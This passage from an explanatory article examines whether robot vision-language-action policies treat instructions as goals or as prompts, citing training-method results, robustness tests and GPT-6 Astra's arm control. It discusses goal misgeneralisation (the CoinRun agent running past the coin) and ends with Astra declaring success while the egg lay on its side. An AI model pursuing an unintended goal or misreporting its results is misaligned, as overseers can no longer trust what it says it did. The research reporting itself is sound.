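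The instructions a model learns to refuse also seem to depend on its training examples. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or random text. It then completed no tasks when given such instructions, although the arm still drifted in some versions. It continued to act on impossible requests, which were not among the examples.

### What training on outcomes adds

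Some developers do train VLAs on outcomes. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Physical Intelligence's policy that learned from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for a success or a large negative number for a failure, so a quick success scores best.

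A separate network estimates the value V(o, ℓ) of the current observation o under instruction ℓ, which in effect predicts how many steps remain until success. As in SayCan, a sentence takes the place of the goal state. The advantage of an action is then

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(oₜ₊N, ℓ) − V(oₜ, ℓ).

If the robot fumbles and the expected time to success goes up, the advantage is negative.

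The advantage enters training as text in the policy's input, not as a weight. The software adds "Advantage: positive" when the advantage is above a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, given that label. When the robot is working, the label is always positive. This is close to how π0.7 uses quality scores, and it keeps the simplicity of cloning while using information about outcomes.

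On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the policy had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to the wrong result. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

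The policy had therefore learned to achieve a particular result more reliably. But Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task, so these gains do not show that a new instruction would give the robot a new goal. The value function is used only during training, not when the finished policy chooses an action. The researchers also describe the policy's exploration as largely greedy. It finds new solutions through random variation in its behaviour or through human corrections, so it is unlikely to find one very different from those it already uses.

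Liu, Gao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenVLA in simulation to put an object on a plate. One version copied 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates paths for the arm. The other trained briefly on 140 demonstrations, then learned by trial and error, with rewards for holding the correct object and for placing it. The table shows average success over three training runs.

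| Test | Cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unseen wording | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Two familiar objects, one of them requested | 61.5% | 75.0% |
| Two unfamiliar objects, one of them requested | 29.7% | 57.8% |
| Unfamiliar starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The largest gains came when something went wrong or the starting conditions were unusual. The reinforcement learning policy recovered from failed grasps and went after objects that had moved, while the cloned policy tended to continue regardless. This difference would be expected if outcomes had affected the training. Part of it may be due to the demonstrations, which came from a motion planner that makes few mistakes and so provides few examples of recovery. Cloning might have done better with human demonstrations.

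The results for language are less impressive than they look, because training always used one object and one plate, so a policy could earn the full reward without using the words. The same is true of the test with unseen wording, such as "the carrot should be placed on the plate". The words mattered only when there was a choice of objects. With two familiar objects, success fell from training conditions by 18.8 percentage points for the reinforcement learning policy and 16.6 points for the cloned one. Training with rewards made the robot much better at completing the task but apparently no better at choosing between familiar objects by name.

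### Wrong goal or habit?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, one agent learned to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Getting the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the far right.

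A VLA that repeats a scene's usual task looks like another example. In Fang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT competently did the wrong thing. The cause is similar too, because in the training data, following the instruction always meant doing the scene's usual task.

But if the usual task were the policy's goal, the policy should still pursue it when circumstances change. A policy with the goal of putting the soup in the basket, for example, would reach for the soup wherever it was. OpenVLA-OFT always reached for the old location in Zhang and colleagues' moved-object test, so its behavior is better described as a habit.

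π0.5 is harder to classify, because it can steer towards an object that has shifted slightly but still often reaches for a remembered place. A more decisive test would be to ask for one object and, when the arm heads for the usual one instead, move the usual one away. If the arm chased it across the table, there would be a good case for a misgeneralised goal.

Training on outcomes could make such cases more common. Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning policy goes after objects that move, but its training scenes had the same ambiguity as CoinRun, because "put the named object on the plate" and "put whatever is there on the plate" earned the same reward. With two familiar objects on the table, the policy grasped the requested one in 82.3% of runs, so it was not relying entirely on the second, simpler rule. A policy that did rely entirely on that rule would pursue the wrong object just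 as persistently, which is a more serious fault than a habit that a small change in the scene can interrupt.

### How far an instruction can redirect the robot

Even a short lookup table can be retargetable, so the important questions are how many outcomes an instruction can bring about, from how many starting states, and despite how much disturbance.

Policies fine-tuned on LIBERO's Goal group do poorly by this standard. They can switch between the group's ten outcomes but rarely reach any other, and most fail when the layout changes. Their instructions work more like a choice among ten learned behaviors than like a goal.

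π0.7 accepts a far wider range of requests, including some that reverse its usual way of sorting, and it works in unfamiliar rooms. Its developers' main tests of instruction following varied the requests and the rooms, but did not systematically move objects or block the arm once a task was under way. Liu and colleagues' policy has almost the opposite profile. It withstands a good deal of interference, but all it learned to do was put an object on a plate.

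SIMA 2 comes closest to combining the two, since it practised many tasks and was rewarded for completing them. But its developers report no test of whether it would redo work that someone had undone.

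## Does the instruction work like a prompt to a language model?

Someone who prompts a language model can expect it to handle rewording, draw on knowledge from pretraining, pick up a task from an example in the prompt, and do better when the prompt is better written. Robot policies do each of these to some degree, but rewording easily disrupts them, and in many systems a separate model does most of the interpreting.

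### Paraphrases and stray remarks

In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) had five paid online workers reword each LIBERO command, and experts discarded any version that changed the meaning. In other trials, the researchers kept the original command and added an irrelevant phrase before or after it. Some were random remarks of 3–5 or 7–10 words, such as one about gloomy weather. Others gave the location of another object, such as "the bowl is in the basket".

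The results on LIBERO's Goal group are the most useful because the scene alone does not reveal the task there. UniAct is a smaller policy, built on a language model with half a billion parameters.

| Policy | Original command | Human paraphrase | Short remark added | Long remark added | Location of another object added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77.5% | 58.2% | 43.5% | 18.9% | 25.5% |
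| UniAct | 67.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 28.5% | 16.0% |
| π0 | 91.5% | 78.5% | 77.9% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

Adding small talk to the command hurt performance more than paraphrasing it, even though the trained command still appeared word for word. With a long remark added, OpenVLA scored only slightly above the 10% expected of a policy that ignores its instruction. When told to turn on the stove, π0 picked up a cup if the command came with a long remark, but not if it was given alone.

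Phrases that resembled commands tended to reduce performance more than random remarks of the same length. In a household simulator, the researchers told an agent called LLARP to find a lid and added that there was an apple on the sofa. LLARP went to the sofa and looked for the lid there. Remarks of this kind cut its success rate from 98.3% to 46.2%. Using a language model to remove irrelevant text before it reached the policies helped mainly with the random remarks.

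These failures suggest that the policies respond to how closely the whole sentence resembles a command from training, and barely distinguish the request from the words around it. The failures also depend on the training data. LLARP still succeeded 83.7% of the time with human paraphrases, probably because its training commands were more varied, as Moskalenko and colleagues suggest.

### How people ask for things

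People who rephrase a written command can still rely on its wording. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (October 2026), Xu and Wu instead collected 750 instructions by showing 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asking what they would tell another person to do.

The instructions stayed short as the tasks grew. They averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one step and 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. People left much of the detail for the listener to work out, and for the longest tasks they mentioned only about a fifth as many separate actions as the tasks required. For example, they wrote "put all the yellow objects in the left bin", where a robot dataset would have one command for the mug and another for the bowl. Robot datasets mostly repeat a few sentence templates that name an action, an object and a destination.

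Xu and Wu then tested π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks from a benchmark called RoboLab, with ten attempts at each task for each type of instruction. It succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Naming the desired outcome instead, as in "The banana should be in the bowl", lowered success only to 33.5%. Giving just a purpose, as in "I want the objects sorted by color", lowered it to 22.8%.

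The drop in success depended heavily on what the policy had to work out. Descriptions it could resolve by looking, such as "the bin on the left", lowered success by 2.8 percentage points, while leaving out the object or destination lowered it by 11.1. On tasks that allowed a collective description, success fell from 23.5% when the instruction listed every step to 13.1% when it grouped steps with a phrase like "all the yellow objects". π0-FAST and a third policy, Cosmos3-Edge, showed the same pattern.

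People often rely on language models to fill in what a request leaves out, and π0.5 did this poorly. But the benchmark may have counted some reasonable results as failures. A robot that put the yellow objects in the right bin and the blue ones in the left would have sorted them by colour, but it would presumably fail a check for the opposite arrangement. Xu and Wu also wrote the fully specified commands in templates from the policy's training data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of complete information from the effect of familiar phrasing.

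### Knowledge that the policy has trouble using

RT-2 showed that a policy can use web knowledge to decide where to put a can. Later policies built from vision-language models often use such knowledge poorly. In the simulated VL-Think tasks, the robot has to put the same object on whichever board shows a named concept. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA succeeded in 55.7% of trials when the instruction named a colour, but in only 16.7% with traffic signs and 13.5% with arrows. π0 succeeded in 45.3% of trials with colours and 6.2% with each of the other two.

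The movement is the same in every case, so most of the difference must come from how well the policy connects the word with the right board. The vision-language models behind these policies probably learned what an arrow looks like. That knowledge probably either remains in the network but has little effect on the arm, or has been damaged by robot training.

### Searching for a better command

Shodiev and colleagues avoided much of this problem without changing the policy's weights. They trained a separate vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to rewrite the user's instruction. It uses the instruction and the first camera image to write one short command, which the policy follows for the whole attempt.

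The rewriter learns by reinforcement learning. For each training example it writes several commands, the policy attempts the task once with each, and each attempt k earns a reward Rₖ that depends on whether the task succeeded. The advantage of a command is

Aₖ = (Rₖ − R̄) / (σ + ε),

where R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes commands with a positive advantage more likely. If all the candidates differed only in grammar, they would probably earn similar rewards and the rewriter would learn nothing. The researchers therefore gave it written guidance, based on earlier failures, to vary the colours, shapes and positions it mentions.

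The rewriter learned to turn "sunrise icon" into "white card with yellow sun" and "champagne glass" into "tall white glass". It raised average success on VL-Think from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA and from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0. TextGrad and GEPA, two general methods for improving prompts, raised OpenVLA's average to 38.6% and 55.2%. In scenes with several objects or plates, where handling errors matter more, the rewriter raised OpenVLA's success only from 57.0% to 64.0%. A rewriter trained in simulation with π0 also helped a different policy on a real arm reach the correct object in 38 of 50 trials, up from 26.

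So these policies do benefit from better-written prompts, as π0.7 did when its developers improved their explanation of the air fryer. But if the best command were always the one closest to the training text, rewording commands could only make the policy's existing behaviours more reliable. The user could not get a new behaviour by describing it. Language models also tend to do better with familiar kinds of text, but their training text is so broad that most requests resemble something in it, whereas a robot dataset with a few templates does not cover most of what people say.

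Shodiev and colleagues' results only partly fit that description. The rewriter replaced "bread" with "brown round object", which is not a standard name for bread but gave the policy information it could use to find the object. Rewriters also worked across policies. In the scenes with several objects, π0 improved from 20.6% to 29.7% with a rewriter trained on OpenVLA's successes, and to 26.8% with one trained on its own. The successful commands therefore did not depend only on the quirks of one network. However, they were short, usually kept familiar words such as "plate", and replaced rare nouns with colours and shapes, so π0 could act on them without learning what a champagne glass is.

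### Which model reads the prompt?

In that example, Qwen interpreted "champagne glass", and the policy only had to find something tall and white. SayCan divides the work the same way, and so does SIMA 2 when it takes instructions from Gemini Pro.

Xu and Wu's study shows why this helps. They gave policies the same fully specified steps either all at once or one at a time. Giving the steps one at a time raised π0-FAST's success rate from 8.2% to 19.5%, though it added no information about the task. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 percentage points. The wording did not change, so the policy evidently depended on starting each short behaviour from a familiar position.

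When the two models are separate, one can test which of them interprets the user's request by giving it straight to the policy. If success drops sharply, the prompt-like behaviour came largely from the upper model. On VL-Think, OpenVLA's success rate was 63.9% with Qwen's instructions but only 24.4% with the original ones, so the higher figure is not evidence that OpenVLA understood the original request.

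In π0.5, one network both writes the next subtask and produces the movements, so prompt-like behaviour can't be attributed to a separate upper model. Even so, the request may work like a prompt only while the network is writing the subtask. In the movement step, that subtask may still just select a trained behaviour.

Where the interpretation happens matters for predicting failures, though a user who just wants a tidy bedroom may not care. The upper model can write a perfect command, and the policy can still ignore it and do the usual task for that scene. Improving the upper model's language understanding does not fix this.

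### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, the robotics company Generalist reported a policy that appears able to learn from an example in its input, an ability that rewriting a command cannot test. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second memory, into which a user can insert a recording of one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The recording contains sensor readings and gripper movements, and usually comes from a person using a pair of handheld grippers. The rest of the memory holds what the robot has just observed. GEN-1.5 then attempts the task with no change to its weights.

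GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. When Generalist instead updated the weights ten times, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. The company also put two demonstrations into the memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in sequence and added movements between them that neither recording contained. In other examples, a demonstration from a simulator worked on the real robot, although GEN-1.5 had never trained on simulated data.

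Earlier systems could also imitate from a single example, but over a narrower range. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) describes one of them, Instant Policy, which learned in simulation to do various pick-and-place tasks from demonstrations supplied at run time. Paxton writes that this ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models and that developers often have to train for it. Generalist says it did not train GEN-1.5 for it. The model learned from continuous stretches of people working, and nothing in its training resembled the jump from an inserted demonstration to the current scene. One of the company's hypotheses is that physical work is repetitive, so a model that learns to predict it may learn to continue a pattern it has just seen.

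It is less clear how much the robot learns from the demonstration. Generalist describes the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, similarly cautions that success may depend on how close the new task is to the pretraining data, according to *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. If GEN-1.5's pretraining data already included many similar zips and jars, the demonstration might only show it which familiar task to do.

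A robot could also infer what to do from the closed jar on the table. The 59% success rate would be more informative if Generalist had also reported the rate in the same scenes with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of something else. The two pouch tasks are better evidence on this point because the robot could do more than one thing with the same object.

GEN-1.5 is the best evidence so far that an input to a robot policy can work like a prompt with an example in it. But that input is a recording of movement, so the result does not show that a language instruction can work the same way. The ability also may not come from language pretraining. About 99% of the parameters in the previous model, GEN-1, were trained from scratch, according to 华尔街见闻, though Generalist has not published the share for GEN-1.5. Generalist and Paxton both argue that many physical tasks are easier to show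 than to describe.

### A language model that moves the arm itself

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that can control a robot arm without a separate policy. The written instruction is part of the model's prompt, along with camera images and the arm's position, and the model writes a target position for the gripper. Ordinary software moves the arm there and returns new images, and the process repeats.

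The best-known evidence is a series of demonstrations. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, slicing cucumbers and solving a Rubik's Cube in simulation. The painting was good by the fifth attempt. These examples show that Astra can do these tasks, but not how often it fails.

Several groups have since measured that. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,100 trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, and compares the results with those of 40 public robot policies. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) uses ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers five benchmarks,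 including one with a humanoid robot that has fingers instead of grippers.

| Test | Study | Astra | Trained robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, average | Zhang and colleagues | 22.5% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| RoboDojo, open-ended instructions | Zhang and colleagues | 31.0% | 2.1% (DM0.5) |
| RoboDojo, precision | Zhang and colleagues | 4.0% | 16.8% (DM0.5) |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | The Galbot Team | 98% | 36% (π0.5) |
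| LIBERO-Plus | Zhou and colleagues | 83.5% | 83.9% (π0.5) |
| Humanoid with fingers | Zhou and colleagues | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α) |

Astra's strengths are nearly the reverse of a typical VLA's. It completed an equation with the right symbol in 40% of trials, a task on which no public policy succeeded. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. On a real robot, Zhou and colleagues measured 40% success without demonstrations. Basic pick-and-place was reliable, while some tasks with tight physical constraints failed every time.

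The comparisons are not perfectly even. On RoboDojo, Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the public policies did not. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark trials, Astra's prompt included a demonstration. But most of the policies had trained on data from the benchmarks, while Astra was not fine-tuned on that data.

The ability is also recent. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9% on RoboDojo with the same software, and Gemini models without gameplay training had similarly failed most of SIMA 2's tests.

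Astra can also use examples in its prompt, although the evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues gave it demonstrations of five difficult tasks, recorded in altered versions of the scene. Its success rate was 64% without a demonstration, 78% with a written list of steps, and 86% with the steps, video frames and recorded movements. It was 46% with only the first and last frames. With 50 attempts per version, only the rise to 86% is clearly more than chance. In 340 matched trials across 34 RoboDojo tasks, Zhang and colleagues found no overall benefit from a single demonstration. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026), Astra averaged 93.8% on five simulated touch tasks with guidance drawn from expert demonstrations, close to the 96.2% of N0-VTLA, one of the four trained policies in the comparison.

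These results change the argument about divided labour, because the model that interprets the request no longer needs a policy to move the arm, though it may still benefit from one. The Galbot Team let Astra supervise π0.5 on ten RoboDojo tasks. π0.5 proposed movements, and Astra either accepted the first part of a proposal or substituted its own movements. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts, compared with 26% for Astra alone and about 16% for π0.5 in published results. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movements. Astra helped by correcting movements rather than by writing clearer instructions, so a system can combine language understanding with trained motor skill without relying on the policy to follow instructions well.

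Speed and token use are reasons to keep the trained policy for now. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, Astra averaged 28 minutes per RoboDojo attempt, over ten times as long as a family of trained policies. In the Galbot Team's trials, working alone used about 23 million tokens per attempt.

Astra also shows that prompt-like and goal-like behaviour can occur together. When Zhou and colleagues gave it readings from touch sensors, it responded to a blocked HDMI plug by correcting the plug's position and trying again. This is a selected example, but a goal should produce this kind of persistence, and Astra received its goal as text in a prompt. Astra is less reliable at judging whether it has reached the goal. In one of the Galbot Team's trials, the task was to stand an egg upright, and Astra declared success with the egg lying on its side.
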